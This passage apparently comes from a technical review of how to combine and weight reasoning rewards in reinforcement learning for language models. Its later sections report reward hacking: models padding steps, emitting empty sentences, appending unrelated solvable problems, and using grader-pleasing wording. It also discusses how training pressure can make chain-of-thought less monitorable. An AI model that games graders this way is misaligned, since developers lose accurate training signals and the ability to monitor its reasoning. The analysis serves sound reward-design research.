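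No formula for combining the marks can make up for an uninformative reasoning mark. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested marks from AI graders, rules for checking intermediate values, and measures of the model's uncertainty, including in weighted mixtures with the outcome reward. None gave a useful signal on either of two datasets at any of three model sizes. Even the plausible marks were specific to one kind of task, such as linear algebra, and didn't carry over to logical inference.

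### From step scores to one reasoning mark

If graders or a reward model score individual steps, the designer first has to combine those scores into P. The usual choices are the product, minimum, mean and sum, which give very different results for long solutions. In the table, every sound step scores 0.98 and a bad step scores 0.1.

| Solution | Product | Minimum | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
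| 5 steps, all sound | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 4.9 |
| 50 steps, all sound | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 49.0 |
| 5 steps, one bad | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| 50 steps, one bad | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 48.1 |

The product estimates the probability that every step is correct, and Lightman and colleagues chose it for that reason. It suits their labels, which stop at the first error, because each score then estimates the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones were. But every score below 1 lowers the product, even when the step is sound. With these scores, a sound solution of about 118 steps would score no higher than the five-step solution with a bad step. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge a slight bias against solutions with more steps. The bias could be much larger for reasoning models, whose traces can run to hundreds of steps.

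The minimum scores a solution by its weakest step. Length has no direct effect on it, but a longer solution gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly gives a low score to 1% of sound steps, 5% of sound five-step solutions and 39% of sound 50-step solutions will contain at least one such score. The minimum also gives a solution with one bad step the same score as a solution with ten equally bad steps.

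The mean lets good steps dilute a bad one. In the table, the long solution with an error scores almost as well as a sound solution. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* uses a mean of this kind, the share of correct steps. One error in five steps gives 0.8, and adding five trivial but correct steps raises the mark to 0.9, which halves the penalty. A mean is safer if a separate rule caps the mark when any step contains a fatal error.

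A plain sum is the least defensible measure of validity, because it gives the long flawed solution almost ten times the score of the short sound one. If the sum contains only deductions, the model can instead avoid losses by writing fewer steps, which may encourage it to skip steps a reader needs.

The best choice also depends on what the scores describe. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, each score covers the whole solution up to that point, so multiplying the scores would count the same error repeatedly. Suppose a five-step solution has a doubtful second step and scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The product is 0.06, but the minimum is 0.5, which matches the reward model's estimate of the chance that the whole solution is sound.

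The reward also needs a rule for neutral steps. Lightman and colleagues counted them as positive in their final system. The choice hardly affected how well their reward model picked among finished solutions, but it could matter more in training. If neutral steps count as negative, a product or minimum of the step scores can fail a correct solution for restating the question. If they count as positive in a sum, the model earns points for restating the question several times. Scoring them at 0.5 doesn't fix this, because four such steps reduce a product to 0.06. A simple alternative is to leave neutral steps out of the validity mark and limit repetition with a separate criterion.

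### Giving later steps more weight

Some schemes penalize early errors more because more of the solution depends on them. Zhong and colleagues do the opposite in *P2S*, to give the model a "grace period" in which it can explore the problem and correct early missteps. Their process score is a weighted average of step scores, and the weights rise along an S-shaped curve:

P = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₘrₘ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

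Here r is the score for a step and w is its weight. The score for an intermediate step measures how much the reasoning so far raises the model's probability of completing a reference solution. The last step's score is based on the probability of the correct answer, given all the reasoning. Weighting later steps more heavily therefore also shifts emphasis from the reasoning toward the answer.

The weighting seemed to help on the reading comprehension test. With the full method, the small model reached 70.7% accuracy, compared with 68.0% when all steps had equal weight. A version with no process score reached 68.4%, so an unweighted process score was apparently no better than none. Zhong and colleagues trained each version with a single random seed, and both their tests were outside mathematics.

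The paper weights steps by a standard sigmoid of the step number, but anyone who copies the scheme has to choose where the curve rises. If the steps are numbered from 1, a five-step solution gets weights of 0.73, 0.88, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99. The first step then has 16% of the total weight and the last has 22%, which is close to equal weighting. Centering the curve on the third step would change those shares to 5% and 35%.

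Late weighting works best when each score covers all the reasoning so far, as in *P2S*. Suppose a five-step solution makes an error in its first step, and the weighting curve is centered on the third. If the solution never corrects the error, every later score stays low. If it corrects the error in the third step, the last three scores recover and the solution gets about 0.84 out of 1. But if graders mark each step on its own, a solution that starts from a false assumption and then reasons correctly from it gets 0.95. Equal weights or a separate penalty for uncorrected errors would be safer in that case.

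### Setting criterion weights from test theory

Rubric authors usually choose the points for each criterion by judgment. Statistical methods instead estimate how much each criterion reveals about a response. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from exam design, where test-makers infer a student's ability from how many questions the student got right and which ones.

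In their model, each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones. A response of quality z meets the criterion with probability

Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The probability is one half when quality equals difficulty. After an AI grader has checked the criteria, the method finds the value of z that best explains the whole pattern of passes and failures, assuming that most responses are near an average of 0. That value becomes the reward. In the paper's example, two responses each meet four of five equally weighted criteria and so score 0.80 under a points scheme, but their estimated qualities are +1.61 and +1.00.

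Yazdani and colleagues prove that, under their model, no fixed set of points is best at every quality level once criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, because a criterion's ideal weight depends on the quality of the response. With a = 1, their formula gives a criterion a weight of 1.6 when the response's quality matches the criterion's difficulty, and 2.4 when it is two units above or below. Surprising results are more informative, so failing an easy criterion should count heavily against a strong response, and passing a hard one should count heavily in favor of a weak response.

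A small network predicts a and b from the wording of the prompt and criterion, and training updates its predictions as the model improves. In tests on medical, scientific and general tasks, a model trained this way met 1.7 percentage points more criteria on average than one trained with fixed points. For two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so the evidence that this method improves responses is modest.

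The clearer benefit was that the method needed less grading. It can choose which criteria to check next by estimating which verdicts would be most informative about the current responses. When the AI grader checked only half the criteria, the resulting model scored within 0.1 points of one trained with fixed points and full grading.

Two simpler methods keep one weight per criterion but adjust it to the current group of responses. According to Yazdani and colleagues, POW3R rescales the rubric author's points by how much responses differ on a criterion, and DIVA uses the variance of the scores. Such weights can be too low for rare reasoning faults, because scores vary little when few responses commit the fault. If one response in eight commits it, the variance is 0.11, compared with 0.25 for a fault in half the responses, so a rare but fatal fault would get less than half the weight of a common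 one.

The kind of errors a grader makes also affects which reward works better. In Yazdani and colleagues' simulations, the test-theory reward was more accurate than a simple share of criteria met when errors were concentrated on particular criteria. The simple share was slightly more accurate when errors affected all criteria equally or when the grader was lenient toward longer responses.

A statistical weight can't replace a judgment about importance. If nearly every response avoids a dangerous drug dose, the criterion does little to distinguish most of them, but a violation may still deserve a veto. The test-theory model also assumes that all the criteria measure a single underlying quality, but answer correctness and reasoning quality can differ, as when a response reaches the right answer by invalid reasoning. If one rubric contained both kinds of criteria, the method would rate such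 a response somewhere in the middle. It is therefore better suited to combining reasoning criteria into P, while the designer sets the weight between P and the answer directly.

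## What models learned under different weightings

Many training experiments compare a reward based only on right answers with one based on both answers and reasoning, or on reasoning alone. These comparisons can show whether rewarding reasoning helps, but choosing a penalty weight requires experiments that change only the weight and keep the model, problems and grader the same.

### Answers and steps in 2022 and 2023

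Uesato and colleagues found that feedback on steps improved models' reasoning far more than it raised the number of right answers. Few-shot models, which started with only a few worked examples in the prompt, reached at least 12.4% of their right answers through faulty reasoning when trained on answers alone. With step feedback, the figure was 3.8%.

Unlike the few-shot models, the model with step feedback had first learned to imitate human-written solutions. That imitation, rather than the reward, may explain part of the improvement.

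Lightman and colleagues trained one reward model on step labels and another on final answers. The first picked a correct solution for 78.2% of MATH problems, and the second for 72.4%. They used both models only to choose among finished solutions, so this result can't show what a model learns when step scores become its reward.

### A rubric in place of the answer check

Mang and colleagues tested what amount to the two extremes of a weighted sum, an answer weight of 1 and an answer weight of 0. They trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the same set of about 9,000 mathematics problems. The first copy earned 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second earned the score that their rubric reward model gave the whole solution, with no separate reward for the answer.

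They then gave each model 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the reasoning behind the right answers.

| Share of problems with at least one | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Right answer whose reasoning passed the check | 26.7% | 62.6% |

The rubric reward raised the second figure, Verified Pass@1024, from about 8 problems to about 19. It also helped the model reach the right answer on more problems, so the gain didn't come only from cleaner reasoning. Part of the gain may come from partial credit, since the rubric reward can rank failed attempts at a hard problem.

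With this many attempts, Gemini has many chances to pass a flawed solution by mistake. In a comparison with human marks, it passed 8 of 152 flawed solutions from the answer-trained model and 1 of 153 from the rubric-trained one. At the higher rate, if a model reached an answer by invalid reasoning 20 times, Gemini would pass at least one of those solutions about two-thirds of the time. These errors probably inflate the answer-trained model's score more, so they are unlikely to explain the improvement.

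Human graders found faulty reasoning in 38% of the answer-trained model's right answers (152 of 403) and 33% of the rubric-trained model's (153 of 457), a difference that could be chance. The number of right answers with sound reasoning rose more clearly, from 251 to 304.

The kinds of fault changed too. Mang and colleagues give these counts for right-answer solutions:

| Fault | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
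|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Outcome irrelevance | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps, where the correct value appears without a valid derivation, fell by 71%. The counts leave out flawed solutions that got full marks under their rubrics, on the grounds that a rubric reward can't correct a fault its rubric misses. The fall across all flawed solutions could therefore be smaller.

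The rise in errors that don't affect the answer (outcome irrelevance) seems to be a side effect of longer solutions with more checking. On the problem about reversing a transformation six times, the answer-trained model reached the right answer only by coincidence. The rubric-trained model solved it properly, then wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) in an optional check. A penalty for any false step would treat these two solutions alike.

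Mang and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture of three quarters rubric reward and one quarter answer reward. They report only how the length of its responses changed, so the experiment can't show whether mixing the two rewards works better than using either one alone.

Sheng and colleagues also tried rewarding reasoning alone, using criteria that the model wrote for itself. Accuracy on two mathematics competitions rose steadily. When they replaced the marks for reasoning with random numbers, accuracy didn't improve and sometimes dropped suddenly, so the marks carried useful information. The answer key still influenced the reward, because a criterion counted only if meeting it correlated with a correct answer.

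They then added the reasoning mark, from 0 to 1, to an answer reward of +1 or −1, so every right answer earned at least 1 and every wrong one at most 0. Compared with using the answer reward alone, this raised average accuracy across seven benchmarks by 1.3 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.9 points for a 4-billion-parameter one, though each model got worse on one benchmark. These gains are much smaller than the ones on AIME 2024, but the AIME gains measured success within 1,024 attempts rather than ordinary accuracy.

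### Marking steps separately

A reward based only on the final answer treats all steps in a response alike, so it reinforces wrong steps when the answer is right and discourages correct steps when the answer is wrong. To measure how often such steps occur, Xie and colleagues had an AI grader check about 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B. Among solutions with right answers, half contained at least one wrong step, and 18.2% of all steps were wrong. Among solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of steps were correct.

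Their method, step-wise rubric rewards, ties each criterion to a step. GPT-5 first solves a problem several times, then compares its right and wrong solutions and writes a rubric. The rubric has up to three kinds of scored criteria, each with its own budget:

- Suggest, for a necessary step in a standard solution: 0.8 in total
- Pitfall, for a known mistake: −1.0 in total
- Bonus, for an especially good idea that isn't required: 1.0 in total

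Criteria of the same kind split that kind's budget equally. One published rubric is for a problem that gives x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4 and asks for xy + 1/(xy). It has three Suggest criteria worth 0.27 each, one Pitfall and one Bonus. The Pitfall is multiplying the two equations and forgetting the 2 in xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12.

During training, an AI grader decides whether a response meets each criterion and which step the criterion concerns. The method adds up the points for each step, then normalizes them against the points for the same-numbered step in other responses. Suppose three of four responses expand the product correctly in step 2 and earn 0.27 each, while the fourth makes the mistake and gets −1.0. After normalization, the first three each score +0.58 for that step and the fourth scores −1.73.

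A Pitfall budget of −0.1 would give the same scores, because normalization again cancels the size of the penalty. The budgets matter only when a step can receive several different totals, for example because different kinds of criteria apply to it. A designer therefore can't copy −1.0 into another reward as a penalty weight. Xie and colleagues didn't test other budgets.

The final advantage for each step is the answer's advantage plus the step's score. If half the answers in the group are right, each right answer has an advantage of about +1. A bad step that scores −1.73 in a solution with the right answer ends up at −0.73, while steps with scores near zero stay positive. Training can then discourage the bad step while reinforcing the rest of the solution, which a single penalty on the whole response can't do.

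A penalty for bad logic only works if the rubric describes the fault. In a sample of 100 responses from training, right answers triggered 2.5% of their Pitfall criteria and wrong answers triggered 24.2%. GPT-5 writes the criteria by contrasting right solutions with wrong ones, so they may mostly describe mistakes that lead to wrong answers. A rubric meant to catch lucky answers would also need examples of invalid solutions that reach the right result.

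Another weakness is that the method matches steps by number. It compares the scores for step 2 of two solutions even if one step sets up an equation and the other solves it.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, also compared marks for whole responses with marks for steps. They trained small models to search medical texts and answer questions. The fifteen criteria included whether a search targeted a real gap in the model's knowledge and whether the evidence applied to the patient. The table gives average accuracy for both studies.

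| Model and task | Answer reward only | Plus whole-response marks | Plus step marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 8B, mathematics | 67.3% | 69.0% | 72.5% |
| Xie and colleagues, 32B, mathematics | 72.3% | 73.1% | 75.8% |
| Xie and colleagues, 8B, code | 59.0% | 58.3% | 59.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 1.7B, medicine | 41.0% | 41.5% | 47.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 4B, medicine | 56.5% | 56.8% | 61.2% |
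| Zhang and colleagues, 1.7B, imitation first | 46.0% | 43.8% | 47.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 4B, imitation first | 57.4% | 57.1% | 59.5% |

In every row, step marks did better than whole-response marks, which sometimes did worse than the answer reward alone. The gains varied a lot. On code, where unit tests check the answers, step marks improved on the answer reward alone by only 0.4 points. For the 32B model on mathematics, nearly all the improvement over whole-response marks came from two of the six benchmarks.

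Zhang and colleagues gave the step marks a weight of only 0.05, compared with 1 for the answer. Even a small weight can matter when attempts at a question are all right or all wrong, because the step marks are then the only signal. Their criteria reward good use of evidence, which may directly help a model find answers, so the result doesn't show that 0.05 is enough to discourage invalid logic.

### What the step marks changed

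Xie and colleagues removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered. Each version in the table trained the 8B model on mathematics.

| Criteria in the rubric | Whole-response marks | Step marks |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest only | 68.5% | 71.4% |
| Pitfall only | 67.7% | 72.0% |
| Bonus only | 68.0% | 70.9% |
| All three | 69.0% | 72.5% |

Rewarding only good steps gave about the same accuracy as penalizing only mistakes. Applying the marks to individual steps mattered more, adding 2.9 to 4.3 points.

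Without the comparison between same-numbered steps, accuracy fell to 56.8%. Responses still earned points for criteria that all of them met, so the model learned to put all its reasoning into one long step that earned those points. The comparison removes this incentive because a criterion that every response meets gives none of them an advantage.

The grader mattered about as much as the choice of criteria. With two other AI graders, accuracy was 70.9% and 71.0%, still higher than with whole-response marks. Two authors checked the original grader's work and agreed with 89% of its verdicts but only 81% of its step numbers, so the grader can penalize the wrong step even when the fault is real.

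The paper also reports that, on AIME 2025, every right answer from the step-trained model had entirely correct reasoning. This claim rests on one solution to each of 30 problems, with an AI grader judging the steps. Only 14 of the answers were right, so the true rate of flawed reasoning among right answers could still be nearly 20%. Two of the 12 right answers from the model trained with whole-response marks had flawed reasoning, but chance alone would produce a gap like this about one time in five. None of the untrained model's four right answers had flawed reasoning either.

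A larger sample of 960 solutions was checked for looping, in which a model keeps repeating or revising its work without reaching a conclusion. Xie and colleagues argue that whole-response rubrics encourage looping because visible self-correction earns points.

| Model | Responses that loop | Self-correction phrases per response |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.8% | 0.9 |
| Whole-response marks | 48.1% | 25.4 |
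| Step marks | 26.5% | 14.8 |

The untrained model looped most often, so whole-response marks can't have created the problem, but they did change its form. The untrained model rarely corrected itself, and since repeated headings and paragraphs also count as looping, it was probably repeating text. The model trained with whole-response marks constantly revised its work. Without a model trained only on answers, the comparison can't separate the effect of the rubric from that of reinforcement learning in general. The lower looping rate with step marks is better evidence, because both trained models used the same rubrics and AI grader.

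### Changing only the weight

*SCRIBE* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, comes closest to directly testing the balance between process and answer. It trained the same 4B model with process weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and gave the rest of the weight to the answer. A process weight of 0.3 worked best on all three tests. On MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, accuracy was 95.8% at 0.3 and 82.7% at 0.7.

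If both marks run from 0 to 1, 0.7 is the only one of these weights at which a wrong answer can outscore a right one, so the sharp fall there is expected. The peak at 0.3 is less certain because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and the 11.6-point lead over the neighbouring weights amounts to between three and four of them.

*ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) reports the opposite trend, with a 7B model improving consistently as the weight on the process reward rose from 0.1 to 0.8. Yet when Mang and colleagues tested three AI graders, the reward model used in that work was the worst at detecting invalid reasoning behind right answers. A heavier process weight can apparently raise accuracy even when the grader is poor at detecting such reasoning.

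These results, and the success of the rubric reward with no separate answer mark, suggest that no single weight suits every grader. Marks that closely track whether a solution works can carry more weight than marks for behaviour that looks helpful. The studies also differ in their models, tasks and reward scales, so this explanation is a conjecture.

In other sweeps, the process mark measured something other than valid logic. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) penalizes a model for copying irrelevant passages from long documents. Accuracy peaked at a middle penalty, but its exact size mattered less than a separate reward for using relevant passages. Removing that reward lowered the average from 81.3 to 72.0.

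In *ProSR* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning about images, quadrupling either of two process weights changed average accuracy by less than one point. But one measure of faulty reasoning fell from 0.0186 to 0.0017 when one weight doubled from 0.05 to 0.10.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trains models to persuade another party and rewards them for shifting its beliefs along the way. At the highest weight on this reward, the model shifted beliefs as far as before, but the other party accepted less often. The paper estimates that group normalization made the effective weight about three times the nominal one. A weight copied from another project can therefore have a very different effect, even with the same formula.

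Giving a quality more weight in the reward doesn't always improve it. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models generate formal descriptions of business processes. A reward that gave 60% of its weight to correct syntax produced worse syntax than another reward in the study. The effect differed between the two model families tested, Llama and Qwen.

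*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) compares video-editing agents trained with no process reward, a process reward with a fixed weight, and one whose weight falls to zero during training. With the fixed weight, agents kept gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a final result.

| Study | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *SCRIBE* | Process weight: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | AIME 2025 accuracy: 51.7%, 63.3%, 51.7%, 33.4% |
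| *ReasonFlux-PRM* | Process weight: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | Consistent improvement as the weight rose |
| *Copy Less, Ground More* | Penalty for copying irrelevant text: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | Average score: 78.4, 81.3, 80.5 |
| *ProSR* | Two process weights, each 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | Average score: 68.5, 69.3, 69.0 for one; 68.8, 69.3, 69.1 for the other |
| *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* | Process weight: 0, 0.5, 1 | At 1, success on new scenarios fell from 25.0% to 17.5% during training |
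| *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* | Weight on syntax raised to 60% | Syntax score of 0.662, against 0.926 with another reward |
| *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* | Process weight: none, fixed, falling to zero | Fixed weight worse than none on all task types but one; the falling weight reduced the problem |

None of these sweeps varies the penalty for invalid logic and then counts how many right answers still rely on invalid logic. To test this, researchers would train copies of one model on the same problems with the same AI grader, using a different penalty size for each copy. People would then check the reasoning in a random sample of each copy's right answers without knowing which penalty it had received. The existing sweeps can help rule out weights that damage accuracy, but they can't identify the best penalty for a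 right answer reached through invalid logic.

### Gates and schedules

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training models by reinforcement learning, describes a run in which the reward added points for desirable behaviour to points for the answer. By step 1,302, the total reward was still rising while accuracy fell. The account proposes a gate that awards points for behaviour only if the answer is right, and argues that tuning the weights of the sum is the wrong remedy.

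The run is good evidence that a sum can fail, but weaker evidence that changing the weights only moves the problem elsewhere, since accuracy in the *SCRIBE* experiments depended strongly on the weight. It also can't show that a gate improves reasoning. A clean test would compare a gate and a sum that use the same marks and weights, much as Liu and colleagues compared gated and ungated rewards for response length.

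*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* tests a milder safeguard, centering process scores by outcome. Without centering, training drifted toward wordy reasoning that the reward model scored highly, and both accuracy and efficiency could fall. With centering alone, results were competitive with those from training only on answers, and often better.

Other designs change the role of the reasoning mark as training proceeds. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) first breaks problems into parts and rewards partial progress, so the model still gets a training signal when every full attempt fails. In the second stage, it returns to the original problems, where a wrong answer earns 0 and a right one earns a mark based on its share of useful steps, local flaws and conciseness.

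In the video-editing experiments, by contrast, a fixed weight on the process reward made that reward rise throughout training, but the outcome reward began to fall after update 30. Reducing the process weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 kept the early guidance while letting later training use only the outcome reward. The agents still reasoned longer and reflected more often than under the fixed weight.

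The two schedules conflict less than they seem to, because they use process marks differently. The video-editing agents earned process points whether or not they finished the task, so pursuing those points eventually competed with finishing it. *SCOPE-RL* uses its second-stage marks only to rank right answers against one another. A designer who wants to penalize invalid reasoning late in training, when right answers are common, has more reason to keep this kind of mark than to phase it out.

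## How models exploit reasoning marks, and which text to grade

A grader that agrees with experts before training can stop agreeing with them once its marks are used as a reward, because the model may find high-scoring kinds of response that the rubric's author never considered. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the reasoning doesn't improve. The form of reward hacking depends largely on how the designer turns marks into a reward.

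### Empty steps and empty solutions

Summing step scores rewards a model for padding its solutions. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on mathematics with a reward for the right answer plus the sum of its step scores. A right answer was worth 5 points and each step up to 1, so six high-scoring steps could earn more than a right answer.

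On a question about the tenth term of a sequence, the trained model wrote lines such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored 0.98 and 0.96. It then wrote steps of a word or two. The last of these steps scored only 0.1 to 0.2 each, but they still added to the total, which reached 146. After one pass through the training data, the model solved 11.2% of the MATH test problems, down from 24.9% before training. A model trained on answers alone solved 30.6%.

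Two changes stopped the padding. One subtracts a threshold from each step score and replaces any positive result with zero, so good steps earn nothing and weak ones lose points. The other gives each step its score minus the next step's score. The differences from any step onward add up to that step's score, so later padding can't raise the total. With both changes, the model reached 31.4%, less than a point above training on answers alone. The second change works only if the algorithm credits each step separately, because the differences summed over the whole response equal just the first step's score.

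Basing the reward on the weakest step also removes the incentive to pad. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three small models on about 8,000 problems. When the reward was the sum of the step scores, training collapsed at update 25. When it was the lowest step score, with no answer checks, training was stable for more than 200 updates. Around update 270, the reasoning score rose while the number of right answers fell sharply, a sign of responses with almost no content, such as "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model scores each step without information about whether anything follows, so it can give a harmless line a high score.

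In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) saw this happen sooner. They trained a small model on AIME problems, rewarding it only with the lowest step score from another reward model. Within 100 updates, the reward reached a perfect 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The table compares three ways of scoring invented responses. The sound solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The flawed one has 0.1 in place of the third score, and the padded one adds six empty steps at 0.5 each. The clipping threshold is 0.7.

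| Response | Sum | Minimum | Clipped sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solution | 3.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Flawed solution | 2.7 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Sound solution with padding | 6.5 | 0.5 | −1.2 |
| One empty sentence scoring 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |

Summing the reasoning marks favors padding, and taking their minimum favors the empty sentence. Clipping gives the empty sentence and the sound solution the same score. An answer check separates them because the empty sentence contains no answer.

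Cheng and colleagues found that adding answer checks for a random tenth of the problems was enough to keep training stable. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 2.7 to 5 points higher than with answer checks on every problem and no reasoning marks. Most of the largest gain came from a single competition test, and the figures are for the best saved version of each model, so the result is stronger evidence of stability than of better accuracy.

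Dividing by the number of steps can also encourage a model to write fewer steps. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained an AI grader to check every step and used its marks to train a 7B model. When they divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the model put its whole solution into one step, since one correct step out of one gives full marks. Cheng and colleagues' model also began writing single-step solutions when their advantage formula penalized solutions with more steps. That single step was extremely long, so someone watching only response length could miss the problem.

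Another of Rahman and colleagues' rewards gave 40% of the weight to the share of correct steps and 60% to the grader's overall verdict. The model began to split simple arithmetic into several steps, and a problem that took 19 steps at update 80 took 39 by update 270. If one step is wrong in each solution, the extra steps raise the reward by only about 0.01. But GRPO can magnify this small difference when every response in a group gets the same verdict.

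Simple rules can catch some padding without an AI grader. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), which trains agents to work through a command line, deducts points for the third identical command in a row, for commands that only wait or exit, and for any step without an action, except the last. Agents earn no points for following these rules, so they can't use them to collect reward.

### Displays of checking and text that pleases the grader

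A reward model may also score one kind of step higher than another. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, the planning steps scored well and some of the steps that carried out the solution scored badly. Summing the rewards therefore strengthened planning and weakened solving, and the model learned to plan without solving anything. Using the minimum reward instead of the sum prevented this because it made every step less likely, with the largest reduction at the first wrong step.

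Rubrics that credit visible checking can produce something like the constant self-correction that Xie and colleagues found under whole-response marks. A warning sign is that the model writes phrases such as "let me verify" more often without correcting more errors.

AI graders can exploit their own rewards too. DeepSeekMath-V2's grader could earn full reward while inventing faults, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes two other cases. At first, the reward measured how much of a human critique the grader's critique covered, and the grader learned to write far too many criticisms. The team then switched to a measure that also penalizes unmatched criticisms. Late in training, the grader repeated identical points, its responses became very long, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. In response, the team had the model that compared the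 critiques check for repeated arguments first.

It is harder to notice when a model learns wording that a reward model scores highly. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small model using scores from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B. The average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded about 4%. On new problems, the original model's solutions averaged 0.25 and the trained model's averaged 0.64. When the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.47, so about 43% of the improvement came from wording. The rest could include credit for elaborate but wrong mathematics, so it didn't necessarily come from better reasoning.

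A rewording test before training might have missed this. On ordinary solutions, rewording changed a larger Skywork reward model's marks by only 0.02 on average, whereas inserting an unfounded assumption lowered them by 0.15. The training experiment is a harsh test, because a 1.5B model can solve few AIME problems, so honest attempts offered little gain. But it shows that a reward model can seem insensitive to style until training selects wording that raises its marks.

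Tiwari and colleagues also searched for such wording directly. They added 100 tokens, typically formatting and connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus", to flawed solutions. On eight solutions that they hadn't used in the search, the 1.5B reward model's average score rose from 0.31 to 0.92. A similar attack raised the 7B version's average score only from 0.32 to 0.38, so a larger reward model may be harder to fool this way.

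Rahman and colleagues found a cruder exploit. Their model attempted the assigned problem, then added an unrelated problem that it could solve. The AI grader judged the added problem and gave full marks. With both kinds of grader that checked steps, the reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates, and test accuracy fell to near zero.

They fixed this by rewarding only responses that contained exactly one answer in the required format, with nothing after it. Under this rule, training with a reward based on the grader's final verdict averaged 47.4% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on the answer key.

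### Why DeepSeek stopped using process reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on the reasoning model of that name, gives three reasons for abandoning process reward models:

- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be unsatisfactory, and human labeling doesn't scale.
- A process reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

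DeepSeek still considered these models good at ranking finished solutions, where the model that wrote them can't adapt to the scores. When training on reasoning tasks, it also avoided reward models that judge only outcomes. For general tasks it used reward models, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

The word "inevitably" is stronger than the smaller experiments support, since format rules, bounded rewards and occasional answer checks all kept training stable for a time. But Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every run that relied only on step scores, and their runs lasted at most 1,000 updates. DeepSeek trained the first version of its model for 10,400 updates, so an exploit that appeared at update 270 would affect nearly all of the run.

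### Private reasoning and the presented solution

Reasoning models usually write private reasoning and then a solution for the user to read. A rubric should specify which of these it covers, because a false step in the solution can mislead the reader, while one in the private reasoning may be part of a useful search.

Training with a reward that penalizes the content of a model's private reasoning may make that reasoning a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer. This matters to developers who read the reasoning to find out why a model failed or whether it is misbehaving.

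*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, warns that training can put indirect pressure on private reasoning even when no reward is computed from it. In ordinary GRPO, for example, one advantage applies to everything in a response, so a good mark for the presented solution also strengthens the private reasoning before it. This pressure is weaker than a direct penalty because the mark doesn't depend on how the private reasoning reads. The paper also warns that extensive answer-only training may make reasoning harder to read, because nothing in the reward favors legibility.

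Earlier work on process feedback seems to support the opposite conclusion. Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023 argued that rewarding reasoning people endorse should make models safer, because outcome rewards can reinforce a process that nobody would approve. But the models in those studies wrote a single text that was both the working and the solution, so neither team had to choose which to grade.

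Grading only the presented solution removes much of the conflict. The developer can require valid support for every claim in it, and a reader can check a proof without knowing how the model found it. But a valid solution doesn't show that the model actually reasoned that way, so rewarding good solutions brings only some of the benefits described earlier. That gap matters most when readers can't check a claim from the text alone, such as a statement that the model ran a test.

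People can still mark private reasoning for research or monitoring, as long as the marks aren't part of the reward. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that repeatedly using private reasoning to find and fix faults in training tasks could still put pressure on that reasoning over many training runs.

### What developers say they grade

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company put no direct optimization pressure on the private reasoning of these two models so that other developers could monitor it and researchers could study it. One drawback is that the reasoning can contain made-up content and language that OpenAI's safety standards wouldn't allow, so the company advises developers not to show it to users without filtering or summarizing it.

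In *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward for helpfulness was based only on the final summary, to minimize interference with the reasoning, while the reward for harmlessness also covered the reasoning. A third reward favored reasoning in the intended language, measured by the share of words in that language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

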